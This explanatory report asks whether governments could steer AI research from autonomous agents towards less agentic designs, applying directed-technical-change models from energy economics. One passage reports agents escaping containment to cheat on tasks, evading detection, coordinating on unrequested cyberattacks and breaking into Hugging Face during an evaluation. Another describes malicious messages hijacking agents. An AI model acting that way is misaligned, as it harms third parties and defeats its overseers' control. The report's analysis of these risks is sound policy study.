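# Can Policy Redirect AI Research Away from Autonomous General Agents?

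## Autonomous agents, less agentic designs and the tools of innovation policy

An autonomous general agent is an AI system that pursues open-ended goals across many kinds of task and takes many steps without human approval. The leading AI companies are working towards such systems. Some researchers would prefer that effort to go into less agentic systems, which predict, explain, advise or do a narrow job, and leave goals and actions to people. Whether governments could bring about this shift is a question of innovation policy. The relevant economic theory, directed technical change, holds that profit incentives decide which technologies researchers improve, as well as how much research they do. Much of the evidence comes from energy, where governments have for decades used taxes, grants, purchases and prizes to favour clean inventions over dirty ones.

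The energy case also helps distinguish three aims for AI policy that people often confuse. Capping the computing power used for training would slow AI down, much as rationing cuts energy use. Better monitoring makes agents safer, much as a filter makes a coal plant cleaner. Redirecting research means changing which designs people work on, which is comparable to developing solar panels. A government could slow AI research or redirect it without doing both.

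### What makes a system agentic

Companies call almost anything an "agent", from a program that answers one prompt to one that handles a customer's complaint over many steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define agents as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning settings where the programmer cannot foresee what will happen next. They rank systems by how much of the program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model produces text that doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, it picks between paths that a programmer wrote in advance. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it also decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code, so it isn't limited to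 a list of permitted actions.

That scale measures autonomy. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, separates autonomy from generality (how many kinds of task a system can do) and capability (how well it does them). All three come in degrees. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but does one simple thing. A small language model can discuss any subject, though none very well, and does nothing by itself. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the best human players but could do nothing else. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, uses a slightly different list: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. It wants systems with plenty of intelligence, few affordances and little goal-directedness.

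*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes how several designs with the same model and tools would handle one job, a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States. In the least autonomous version, the software is an adviser. The user plans the work, opens the browser and chooses the sources, while the software suggests search terms, summarises a document on request and completes lines of code. A supervised agent drafts the plan and waits for the user to amend it. It then reads the literature, asks which areas deserve a closer look and checks its references with the user, who can pause it at any step. In the most autonomous version, the user is only an observer. The agent would pick the sources and datasets, run the analysis and hand over a finished report without anyone approving the steps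 along the way.

The essay concludes that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, defining autonomy as how far the developer designs the agent to operate without its user's involvement. On this view, less agentic systems would take hardly any new science, since a company could produce one by making its agent stop and ask for approval. Bengio's group thinks the problem starts in training, where models learn to imitate people, including their drives, and are then rewarded for answers that human raters like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not show in the system's answers to users. Adding an approval step does not fix that problem. So people who agree that AI should act less on its own can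 still disagree about whether the research has to change or only the products.

### Four alternative designs

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described an early alternative to a single general agent, which he called comprehensive AI services. Many services would each do a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, and some would develop new services. Together they could do any task a general agent could, but none would have long-range goals of its own. This was partly a forecast, because Drexler thought ordinary research and development was already heading that way. Six years later, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the leading companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents.

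Aguirre advocates "tool AI", which stays a controllable instrument because it does not combine high autonomy, generality and capability. He would allow systems with two of the three, under careful management, and forbid systems with all three. He accepts that tools can be dangerous, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. The makers of a tool that acts by itself would have to quantify its chance of failure and justify the figure, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. *Keep The Future Human* also suggests combining several AI components and ordinary software into larger systems whose workings people can monitor, an idea close to Drexler's.

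"Scientist AI" is the most technically detailed proposal. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a system that combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities. They foresee using it as a tool for human scientists, as a guardrail that checks what other AI agents propose to do, and as an aid to building more powerful AI safely. The 2026 paper explains how such a predictor might avoid acquiring goals. Software first rewrites the training text so that "someone claimed X" and "X is true" become different kinds of statement, and the model learns to explain people's claims without adopting them. Training never rewards the model for what happens in the world after it gives an answer, a property that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Separate code that humans can audit carries out any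 actions, such as running a search, and the predictor estimates the probability of harm before that code releases an answer.

From this they prove a bound on the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor. Under stated assumptions, that chance is very small, because a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions to cause serious harm. Such predictors are rare among all the possible ones, and nothing in the training favours them. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The paper lists requirements for the step that rewrites the text but gives no finished algorithm. The bound does not cover human misuse or honest mistakes, and nothing in the design prevents someone from building an agent around the predictor. LawZero is itself working on agentic extensions, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

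LawZero is well funded but has not yet demonstrated a working product. It started with US$30 million and had passed US$35 million by August 2025, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). The chip maker NVIDIA gave it computing resources in July 2026, but LawZero's announcement (2026) did not state their value. Canada and Germany committed much more on 16 September 2026. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reported that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million in public money, but LawZero's own announcement (2026) said "up to" C$300 million, so the figure is a maximum. The money is meant to fund more researchers, an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing facility in Canada. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had roughly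 40 staff that summer and had not decided what its eventual product would be. In November its research page listed papers but no released model. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, an admiring excerpt from a book of Canadian ideas.

The first of those products will probably be a guardrail for other companies' agents. Economists would call this a grey innovation, an improvement that makes a harmful technology less harmful but may also increase its use. A company that can add a trustworthy monitor to its agent has one more reason to sell the agent. In its first years, the largest public grant so far to a less agentic design may therefore do more to make agents safer than to replace them.

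Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan approach the subject through AI's effects on work and wages. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) dispute the belief that AI's inner logic leads to automating everything people do. They propose "white box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties while they work, so that a person can step in halfway. Building these agents requires records of how people work as well as what they produce. Programmers have left such records in public code repositories, but lawyers and doctors mostly have not. For contrast, Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents produce finished programs that no human can read. Programmers would have nothing to check or improve, and the agents would replace them. Some white box agents could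 still be quite autonomous, but a person could see and redirect more of their work.

### Why some want a tilt and others do not

Mitchell and colleagues give the plainest argument for favoring less autonomous systems: the more control users cede to a system, the more risk people run. They make this argument for one value after another. A language model that gets a fact wrong misleads one reader. If the same model chooses tools, it can pick the wrong one, and if it runs for many steps, each error can cause more. A malicious message can hijack an agent and make it send out confidential files, whereas a system that only advises could only give bad advice. Their evidence comes from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. It explains persuasively how harm could grow with autonomy, but it includes no measured rates of harm at each level. They oppose only the top level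 of autonomy, where systems write and run their own code beyond set limits, and they think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

Events have since supplied some of what that argument lacked. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), points to agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated on cyberattacks nobody had asked for. In one case in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and colleagues had written their paper. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that about 700 agents took part.

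One argument against redirecting research is that agents do valuable work. They can now turn a one-line request into finished software, and customers pay for them because they do not have to supervise each step. A system that only gives advice leaves most of that work to the user. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that assistance to users is one of the benefits that rise with autonomy. Aguirre thinks that the world "may lose surprisingly little" by keeping to tools, yet he accepts that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive and considers this a real loss. Someone who gives that loss more weight than he does, or who expects engineers to make agents safe soon enough, has good reason not to redirect research. Much depends on whether less agentic systems can compete with agents, and economists also dispute whether the market favours agents too heavily in the first place.

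### Four levers and two reasons to use them

Governments have four main ways to change what researchers work on. A tax raises the cost of making or using the disfavoured technology, which makes improving it less profitable. A research subsidy, such as a grant, a tax credit or free computing time, lowers the cost of working on the favoured one. A government can also create a market for the favoured technology by buying it or helping others to buy it, or offer a prize to whoever first meets a stated target. An advance purchase commitment, which falls between a purchase and a prize, is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets set terms. Economists call research subsidies "push" because the public pays during the research and bears the loss if it fails. They call purchases and prizes "pull" because the public pays only for results. The Canadian and German funding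 for LawZero is push, as is most of the American "Apollo project" for controllable AI that Aguirre calls for, which would include public programmes in secure chips and in mathematical proofs that a system has, for example, a working off-switch.

The standard case for using any of these tools is that private profit and public benefit can differ in two ways. The first is unpriced harm. Suppose a project costs a company 40, earns it 60, and exposes strangers to expected losses of 35. The company goes ahead, and society is 15 worse off. A tax or liability rule that charged the company for the 35 would stop it. The second is the knowledge spillover, the benefit an inventor's work gives to others who did not pay for it. Suppose a project costs 40, earns its inventor 30, and is worth another 50 to rivals and users who learn from it. Society would gain 40, but no company will fund the project without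 a subsidy.

Unpriced harm is the only clear reason for a government to favor one AI design over another. Nearly all research produces spillovers, so they alone would justify a grant to a team improving agents as readily as one to LawZero, unless one design's discoveries spread further than the other's. The economic case for favoring less agentic designs therefore depends heavily on how much harm agents do, or might do, that their makers will not pay for.

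### Patents as a measure of direction

To find out whether a policy has worked, someone has to measure what researchers are working on. In energy, economists mostly count patents. An application includes a date, the inventors' names and addresses, references to earlier patents, and codes for the type of technology. The European and American patent offices share a classification with a section for technologies that limit climate change or help people adapt to it. An economist can count each car maker's applications for electric and petrol engines by year and check whether the ratio changes after fuel prices rise. Even in energy, the counts are rough, because most patents are worth very little, a few are worth a great deal, and companies keep some inventions secret.

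The method works poorly for AI. Researchers publish much of the field's knowledge as papers and open code, and companies keep much of the rest secret, including training methods, data and model weights. American courts have made abstract software ideas hard to patent since the Supreme Court's *Alice* decision of 2014. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after its first filing, by which time an AI method may be out of use. A more basic problem is that the codes do not separate agents from advisers, and often nothing in the invention would allow it. A better language model improves both, and the same model can serve as either, depending on what a developer connects it to. The alternatives are papers, grants, hiring and computing budgets, but someone would have to judge case by case which of them count as less agentic. LawZero's guardrail would be hard to classify because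 it is a predictor with no goals, but its first job is to help companies deploy agents.

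## How prices, market size and past research direct new research

Patent counts can show which way research is heading, but explaining why takes a theory of what researchers gain from each choice. The economist John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. In 1998 Daron Acemoglu of MIT added market size to the explanation. As more people went to college, inventors had more customers for technologies that graduates use. Those technologies could raise graduates' wages even as graduates became more common. *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics* (Hémous and Olsen, 2021) describes how economists extended this reasoning from wages to energy.

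Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues developed the standard energy model in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). They studied whether a government could move research from fossil fuels to clean energy, and how long it would have to keep intervening. *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper on AI and investment in renewable energy, calls the model canonical.

### The two-sector model

Imagine an economy that makes a single final good from two inputs, clean energy and dirty energy. If Y(c) and Y(d) are the amounts of each, and the sign ^ marks a power, final output is

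Y = [Y(c)^((ε−1)/ε) + Y(d)^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. If clean energy becomes 1% cheaper relative to dirty energy, buyers raise the ratio of clean to dirty by about ε%. The inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1, like electric and petrol cars, and complements if it is below 1, like energy and the machinery that runs on it. For AI, ε would measure how readily customers accept an adviser in place of an agent.

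Each sector produces its input with workers and machines, and α measures how heavily production relies on the machines. Research improves them. At the start of each period, every scientist picks a sector and starts work on a random machine there. The scientist succeeds with probability η(j), where j is the chosen sector, and success makes the machine better by a proportion γ. A successful scientist then has a monopoly on the improved machine for one period. If s(j,t) is the share of all scientists who choose sector j in period t, the average productivity of that sector's machines, A(j,t), grows according to

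A(j,t) = (1 + γη(j)s(j,t)) × A(j,t−1)

Scientists always build on the best existing machine in their own sector and learn nothing from the other sector. The number of scientists is fixed, so every scientist who joins the clean sector leaves the dirty one.

Each unit of dirty energy damages the environment, which recovers only at a limited rate. If dirty production grows without end, the environment eventually becomes unable to recover. Acemoglu and colleagues call this an environmental disaster. Nobody pays for the damage, so the scientists don't take it into account in their choices.

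### What makes one kind of research pay better

Scientists go where they expect the larger profit. Dividing the expected profit from clean research, Π(c), by the expected profit from dirty research, Π(d), gives

Π(c)/Π(d) = [η(c)/η(d)] × [p(c)/p(d)]^(1/(1−α)) × [L(c)/L(d)] × [A(c,t−1)/A(d,t−1)]

where p is the price of each input and L the number of workers who produce it. Scientists choose clean research if the ratio is above 1 and dirty research if it is below. Apart from the odds of success, three things move it. The price effect, in the second bracket, favours the input that sells for more. This is normally the backward one, because poor machines make it expensive to produce. The market size effect favours the sector with more workers, since they need more machines. The direct productivity effect favours the sector whose machines are already better, because that is what the scientist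 builds on.

Prices and employment themselves depend on productivity, so they can be eliminated from the formula. Competition sets the relative price p(c)/p(d) at [A(c,t)/A(d,t)]^(−(1−α)). Raised to the power 1/(1−α), this becomes A(d,t)/A(c,t), the ratio of dirty to clean productivity. If dirty machines are twice as productive as clean ones, the price effect doubles the relative profit from clean research and the direct productivity effect halves it. Apart from the current period's improvements, the two effects cancel for any value of ε, so market size determines which sector's research is more profitable.

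Workers divide between the sectors according to

L(c)/L(d) = [A(c,t)/A(d,t)]^(−φ), with φ = (1−α)(1−ε)

Putting all this together gives the reduced form:

Π(c)/Π(d) = [η(c)/η(d)] × [(1+γη(c)s(c,t))/(1+γη(d)s(d,t))]^(−φ−1) × [A(c,t−1)/A(d,t−1)]^(−φ)

The middle bracket adjusts for improvements during the current period and usually makes little difference. The last bracket matters most, and its effect depends on whether ε is above or below 1.

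When ε exceeds 1, φ is negative and scientists work on the more advanced technology. Buyers switch easily between kinds of energy, so they mostly buy the cheaper one, and the sector that makes it employs most of the workers. With α = 1/3 and ε = 3, if clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones, the clean sector has about 0.40 times as many workers as the dirty sector, and clean research earns about 0.40 times as much as dirty research. When ε is below 1, φ is positive and scientists work on the less advanced technology. Buyers need both inputs in fairly steady proportions, so the backward sector becomes a bottleneck and draws more workers and spending. With ε = 0.5 and the same productivity gap, research on the weaker technology would earn about 1.26 times as much as research on the stronger one.

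The history of energy-saving inventions fits the second pattern. John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson found that American firms could hardly replace energy with labour or capital in the short run, and that energy-saving technical change accelerated after the oil shocks of the 1970s, as Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022) report in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*. Energy had become the bottleneck, and inventors worked on saving it without anyone having to redirect them.

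The opposite happens when clean and dirty technology are substitutes. If dirty technology starts far enough ahead, all the scientists work on it and clean technology stops improving. For example, if clean machines start at 50% of the productivity of dirty machines and dirty machines improve by 10% in one period, clean machines fall to about 45%, and clean research becomes even less profitable. Economists call this path dependence, which means that past research in one direction tends to make further research in that direction profitable. Dirty production and the damage it causes then grow without end.

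### How long a government must intervene

A government can change this by subsidising clean research. A subsidy q paid in proportion to profits multiplies the profit ratio by (1 + q), and a large enough q moves every scientist to the clean sector. Clean machines then improve while dirty ones do not. Once clean machines are far enough ahead, research on them is profitable without the subsidy, and the government can end it. This works whenever ε exceeds 1. Whether it also prevents the disaster depends on how dirty production changes afterwards. In the long run, dirty production changes in proportion to A(c)^(α+φ).

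Acemoglu and colleagues call the clean and dirty inputs strong substitutes if ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 when α is 1/3. With ε = 3, the exponent α + φ equals −1, so every 10% improvement in clean machines eventually cuts dirty production by about 9%. A temporary subsidy is then enough to prevent environmental disaster, provided the environment starts in good enough condition.

If ε lies between 1 and 1.5, the inputs are weak substitutes. The subsidy still moves scientists permanently to clean technology, but dirty production keeps growing even though no one improves dirty machines anymore. Better clean machines make the economy richer, and some of the extra output goes into building more dirty machines. With ε = 1.2, dirty production would grow by about 2% each time clean machines improved by 10%. The government therefore has to restrain dirty production permanently, even after the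 scientists have switched.

When the two inputs are complements, redirection fails. Without any policy, scientists work on the less advanced technology until it catches up, then divide between the two, equally if the odds of success are the same. A temporary subsidy has no long-run effect. The economy cannot grow without using more of both inputs, so only an end to growth would prevent the disaster.

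Clean and dirty energy are probably strong substitutes. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite two studies, one using national data and one using data on individual producers, that estimate the elasticity of substitution (ε) between them at 2 to 3. Two other studies found values above 3 for electricity generation.

The 2012 paper also considers a case with only one kind of machine, which scientists can make either more productive or less polluting. A research subsidy can still prevent a disaster, but it slows growth because it takes scientists away from raising productivity. The subsidy also has to be permanent, because research on pollution improves the old machine rather than replacing it, and the market never sustains that research on its own. LawZero's planned guardrail for AI agents would be a similar invention, since it would make agents safer without replacing them.

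### A worked example

The paper's footnotes give formulas for the size and length of the subsidy. The example here assumes α = 1/3, ε = 3, and equal odds of success in both sectors. It also assumes that whichever sector has all the scientists grows 10% per five-year period, and that clean machines start half as productive as dirty ones. Then φ = (2/3) × (−2) = −4/3.

A scientist who expects all the others to stay with dirty technology would earn only 0.5^(4/3) ÷ 1.1^(1/3), or about 0.38, times as much from clean research as from dirty research. To make clean research more profitable, the government must multiply its profits by more than the inverse of that ratio, 2.60, which takes a subsidy of more than 160% of profits.

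The subsidy can fall as the gap closes. By the same formula, the required subsidy is about 129% in the second period, 102% in the third, 56% in the fifth and 7% in the eighth. After eight periods, or forty years, clean machines are about 7% better than dirty ones and the subsidy can end. It can't end as soon as the two are equal because, with these numbers, research is slightly more profitable in whichever sector other scientists choose. Clean technology must therefore lead by about 2.4% before a scientist will choose it regardless of what the others do. Expectations also affect the initial subsidy, which would only need to be 144% if every scientist were confident that the others would switch to clean research.

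The table compares this case with a wider gap and with closer substitutes. The fourth column converts the subsidy into the share of research costs a government would have to pay for the same return per dollar spent.

| Clean productivity at the start | ε | Opening subsidy, as % of profits | Equivalent share of research costs | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half of dirty | 3 | 160% | 62% | 8 periods (40 years) |
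| One quarter of dirty | 3 | 555% | 85% | 15 periods (75 years) |
| One half of dirty | 10 | 10,207% | 99% | 9 periods (45 years) |

Lowering the starting point from one half to one quarter doubles the gap. The required profit multiple therefore rises by a factor of 2^(4/3), or about 2.5, from 2.60 to 6.55. At 10% a period, closing the gap also takes seven more periods.

When clean and dirty energy are closer substitutes, the subsidy must be much larger. With ε = 10, φ is −6, and clean machines half as productive as dirty ones attract only 1/64 as many workers, because almost every buyer chooses the cheaper energy. Clean research then has hardly any market, so the government must pay nearly the whole cost. The length of the subsidy barely changes, since it depends mainly on how far clean technology is behind. Easy substitution makes the first years of a transition harder, but it makes the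 switch more complete once the favoured technology is ahead.

The economy grows more slowly during the transition because scientists spend years improving machines that few people yet use. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this slowdown by the number of periods the economy needs to reach the output it would have reached in one period without the policy. In the example, it needs three periods when clean technology starts at half, five when it starts at a quarter, and seven when it starts at half but ε is 10.

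### The calibrated model

To get closer to real policy, Acemoglu and colleagues set the starting productivities to match world production of fossil and non-fossil energy between 2002 and 2006, and defined a disaster as 6°C of warming. They tried ε at 3 and 10, and two discount rates, the yearly rates at which a planner marks down future welfare. The economist Nicholas Stern favoured 0.1%, which gives future generations nearly full weight, and the economist William Nordhaus favoured 1.5%.

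In three of the four combinations, the best policy moves all research to clean technology immediately. In the fourth, with ε = 3 and Nordhaus's discount rate, the switch comes around year 50 and temperatures keep rising for about 300 years, almost to the disaster level. Clean energy reaches 90% of the total within 30 years when ε is 10, but takes more than a century when ε is 3, even if research switches immediately.

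The next table gives the losses from two departures from the best policy, as percentages of consumption in every period.

| | ε = 10, rate 0.1% | ε = 10, rate 1.5% | ε = 3, rate 0.1% | ε = 3, rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting 10 years late | 8.50 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.04 |
| Starting 30 years late | 16.49 | 0.79 | 5.52 | 0.20 |
| Using a carbon tax alone | 1.02 | 1.66 | 1.92 | 3.15 |

The 8.5% loss from a ten-year delay is the highest of four figures, and it falls below 1% with the higher discount rate. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. The loss is larger when the inputs are close substitutes, because improvements to dirty machines during the delay become almost worthless once the economy has switched.

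In the calibration, the subsidy is lower and ends sooner at ε = 10 than at ε = 3, which seems to contradict the worked example. The results differ because the example held the productivity gap at one half, whereas the calibration infers it from observed market shares. If clean energy production is a quarter of dirty production, the model implies that clean machines are 50% as productive as dirty ones when ε is 3, but 81% as productive when ε is 10. When buyers switch easily, a much worse product could not hold that much of the market. Anyone who applies the model to AI therefore has to estimate the gap and the elasticity together, because the value assumed for one changes the estimate of the other.

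### Why a tax works better with a research subsidy

A tax on dirty energy also steers research. A tax of τ, as a share of the price, multiplies the profit ratio by (1 + τ)^ε. In the worked example with ε = 3, a tax of about 38% would draw scientists to the clean sector as effectively as the 160% subsidy. With ε = 10, a tax of 59% would replace the subsidy of 10,207%.

The smaller percentages understate the effect of a tax, which changes what people buy today as well as what scientists work on. In the ε = 3 example, clean energy makes up about a fifth of production before the policy. A research subsidy leaves that share alone while the machines improve. A 38% tax immediately raises it to about two fifths, so the economy makes much more of its energy with machines that are still half as good. With ε = 10 and a discount rate of 1.5%, Acemoglu and colleagues found that a carbon tax alone would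 have to start 40 times higher than one combined with a subsidy. The best policy uses a moderate tax to reduce current pollution and a subsidy to redirect research.

A carbon tax equal to the damage from emissions doesn't fully correct the market's mistake, because inventors put little weight on benefits that arrive after they stop earning from their inventions. In *Green Innovation and Climate Policies*, a 2024 lecture, David Hémous, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, compares solar panels with gas power plants. Much of the social value of a better solar panel comes from the better panels that others later build on it, and its inventor collects little of that value. A better gas plant delivers most of its value soon, while its inventor still earns from it. If the economy is going to move away from gas, the market undervalues solar research more than gas research.

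The model exaggerates this short-sightedness by assuming that every patent expires after one period. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous show that the argument still holds if patents last forever and later inventors compensate earlier ones for lost profits, because an inventor still earns nothing from the improvements that others build on the invention. But a research subsidy may be unnecessary in models where permanent patents protect entirely new products rather than improvements to existing ones. The case for a subsidy is also much weaker when clean and dirty technologies are complements, because a carbon price can then achieve most of what is needed. Supporters of a subsidy for less agentic AI would need to argue that later researchers will build on such systems rather than on others.

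### Changing the model's assumptions

The 2012 model has two technologies and no individual firms, and scientists in one sector can never use a discovery from the other. *Transition to Clean Technology* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016) replaced it with a more realistic model of American energy. The new model has many product lines, in each of which a clean and a dirty technology compete for the whole market. Most successful research improves a technology by one step, raising its productivity by about 6%. The other 4% of successes, a figure based on patent data, are breakthroughs that put a technology one step ahead of the best existing one, whether clean or dirty. A backward technology can therefore overtake its rival with a single breakthrough, which weakens path dependence but doesn't remove it.

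They estimated the model from records of American firms' research spending, patents, sales and employment between 1975 and 2004. To measure the technology gap, they counted the patents of clean-energy and dirty-energy firms in each industry and treated roughly 178 patents as one step. Dirty technology led in 87% of industries. The lead was usually small, but in 11% of product lines it was at least 20 steps, which means dirty technology was more than three times as productive. AI's patent record is too patchy to measure a gap this way.

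Without any policy, clean research in the 2016 model soon stops and the world warms by a further 11°C in 200 years. The best policy combines a research subsidy with a carbon tax. The subsidy starts very high and shrinks over time, while the tax starts low, climbs to almost 90% over 130 years and returns to zero by about year 180. Together they keep warming under 2°C. A carbon tax alone has to rise above 300%, at a cost equal to 1.9% of consumption. Combining the two is therefore still the better policy in a quite different model with better data.

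If a government had to keep the same policy for two centuries, the best combination would be a subsidy that pays 63% of clean research costs and a carbon tax of 13%, and the loss compared with the ideal policy would be only 1% of consumption. Falling short of what is needed to redirect research is far more serious, because in models with path dependence a policy that is slightly too weak can achieve almost nothing in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that federal funding gave clean firms the equivalent of a 43% research subsidy relative to dirty ones. Without a carbon tax, that subsidy fails to redirect research, and when they applied it to the whole world, the eventual loss was close to 100% of welfare. Adding a carbon tax of 23% shifts research towards clean technology and reduces the loss to 1.2%.

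Delay does less harm in the 2016 model, where waiting 50 years costs 1.7% of consumption. The best policy after such a delay is gentler, because the gap is by then too wide for a quick switch to be worthwhile, and the transition takes about 300 years. These results assume that damage rises smoothly, without the point of no return in the 2012 version. With damage five times as large, the cost of delay rose to about 12.5% and the best policy after it became more aggressive. The 1.7% figure is therefore a poor guide for anyone who thinks the main danger from AI agents is a single irreversible catastrophe.

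Both models keep the number of scientists fixed, so each gain for clean research is an equal loss for dirty research. A real subsidy might also attract new people or bid up salaries, so the favoured technology could advance without slowing its rival. Both models also start with a clean technology that works. In the 2012 formula, the required subsidy grows without limit as clean productivity approaches zero, so the model offers little guidance on inventing an alternative from nothing, which limits its usefulness for designs such as Scientist AI.

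The calculations also assume that the government can commit to a policy for decades. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe work by Acemoglu and Will Rafey on what happens when it can't. If someone finds a better way to cool the planet artificially, firms may expect lower carbon taxes and do less clean research now, which can raise emissions. Better monitors for AI agents could have a similar effect if investors came to expect governments to regulate agents less strictly.

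## Whether markets favour agents too much

The energy models start from a premise few economists dispute, that people who burn fossil fuels do not pay for the damage. Applying these models to AI requires showing that the market's choice of designs is wrong in some similar way. In the best-known attempt, *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that companies put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into making workers' skills more valuable.

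### Why companies might automate too much

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson sort new technologies into five kinds by how each affects expertise, meaning know-how that a job requires and few people have. Most of their examples come from electrical work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall |
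| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A device that lets a medical technician read blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for those already doing the job |
| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks, which electricians had to learn to install | Rises |

They count only technologies that create new tasks as unambiguously good for workers. A tool that makes workers more productive can still lower their wages if the price of their work falls faster than their output rises. New tasks have mattered a great deal in the past. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had specialities that did not exist in 1940.

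The most precise argument from Acemoglu and colleagues concerns rents, the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a firm pays a technician $100,000, the technician's next best job pays $80,000, and a machine that does the same work costs $90,000. The firm saves $10,000 by buying the machine. The economy loses $10,000, because it spends $90,000 on machinery to free labour worth $80,000. They cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn rents. Some managers also automate to weaken a union.

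The other two arguments are about the companies that develop AI. The leading companies have built their expertise and sales around automation software for businesses, and start-ups that want to sell to them or build on their platforms have reason to do the same. The field also has a professional ideal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Acemoglu and colleagues think this ideal leads researchers towards systems that replace people, even where systems that help people would be profitable.

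These last two arguments are weaker than the one about rents. If companies overlook profitable tools for workers, a competitor can make money by selling them, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the market might eventually correct itself. They also have no good measure of how much AI research goes into automation, and they call their evidence anecdotal.

They suggest nine policy directions. Governments could use their spending on health care and education to encourage tools that help staff, hire more AI experts, direct research grants towards collaboration between people and AI, and run prize competitions. They could also tax labour and software more equally, enforce antitrust law, give workers a say in how employers use AI, protect workers' expertise from unpaid use as training data, and loosen occupational licensing. None of the nine distinguishes systems that act alone from systems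 that advise.

### Replacing workers is different from acting alone

Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI products for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay in the United States is $79,000. The first, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, uses cameras on a hard hat to follow the work and gives an untrained person instructions for each step. The second recommends tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who makes the decisions. The third trains aircraft mechanics to work on spacecraft. The Automator would lower mechanics' pay the most, because airlines would no longer need their training. But it would rank low on most scales of autonomy because it never touches the aircraft, so a subsidy for less agentic systems might well cover it.

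An agent can also help workers, as Unger and Narayanan intend their white box agents to do. Such agents would need to be fast as well as open. Unger and Narayanan point out that if a colleague left the room for 20 minutes to think about every question, you would be delegating to that person instead of having a conversation. Some of the research that makes agents more capable might therefore also make them better partners.

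A tool's design does not always determine whether it helps workers or controls them. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for low-wage workers, guides cleaners through their tasks and uses a camera to check the results. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two tools are technically similar but that their owners want very different things from them. The researchers cannot say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion to control workers.

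One of the nine policies could hurt the kind of agent that helps workers. Acemoglu and colleagues want workers to have more control over recordings of their expertise, since employers can use these to train a replacement. Unger and Narayanan describe a "quiet gold rush" for such recordings, in which Meta studies its own employees. But white box agents need the same recordings, so a strict rule would slow them down along with the agents that replace workers.

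A policy to help workers is therefore a poor substitute for a policy against autonomous agents, because it would discourage some systems that only give advice and encourage some that act. Anyone who wants less autonomy because of accidents or loss of control (people no longer being able to correct or stop an AI system) needs a separate argument about those harms.

### When private research goes in the wrong direction

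In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) argued that private research leans too far towards a technology that does more unpriced harm than its rival, or whose sellers can charge a higher markup over cost. The markup matters because inventors pursue profit, which is only part of the value they create. In American health care, Acemoglu estimated markups of 170% for companies that treat disease and 46% for those that prevent it. On those figures, the ratio of treatment technology to prevention technology should be less than half what the market produces. If companies can charge higher markups on agents than on advisers, research could favour agents too much even if agents were harmless.

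When markups are equal and only one technology does harm, the condition becomes

best ratio ÷ market ratio = (1 − τ)^(σ/(1−δσ))

Each ratio compares how advanced the harmful technology is with how advanced the rival technology is. τ is the unpriced harm relative to the technology's contribution to output. σ measures how readily the economy switches between the workers tied to each technology, and δ measures how much past research in a field helps new research in it. The formula holds when δσ is below 1. Above that, path dependence is so strong that the best policy puts every scientist in one field.

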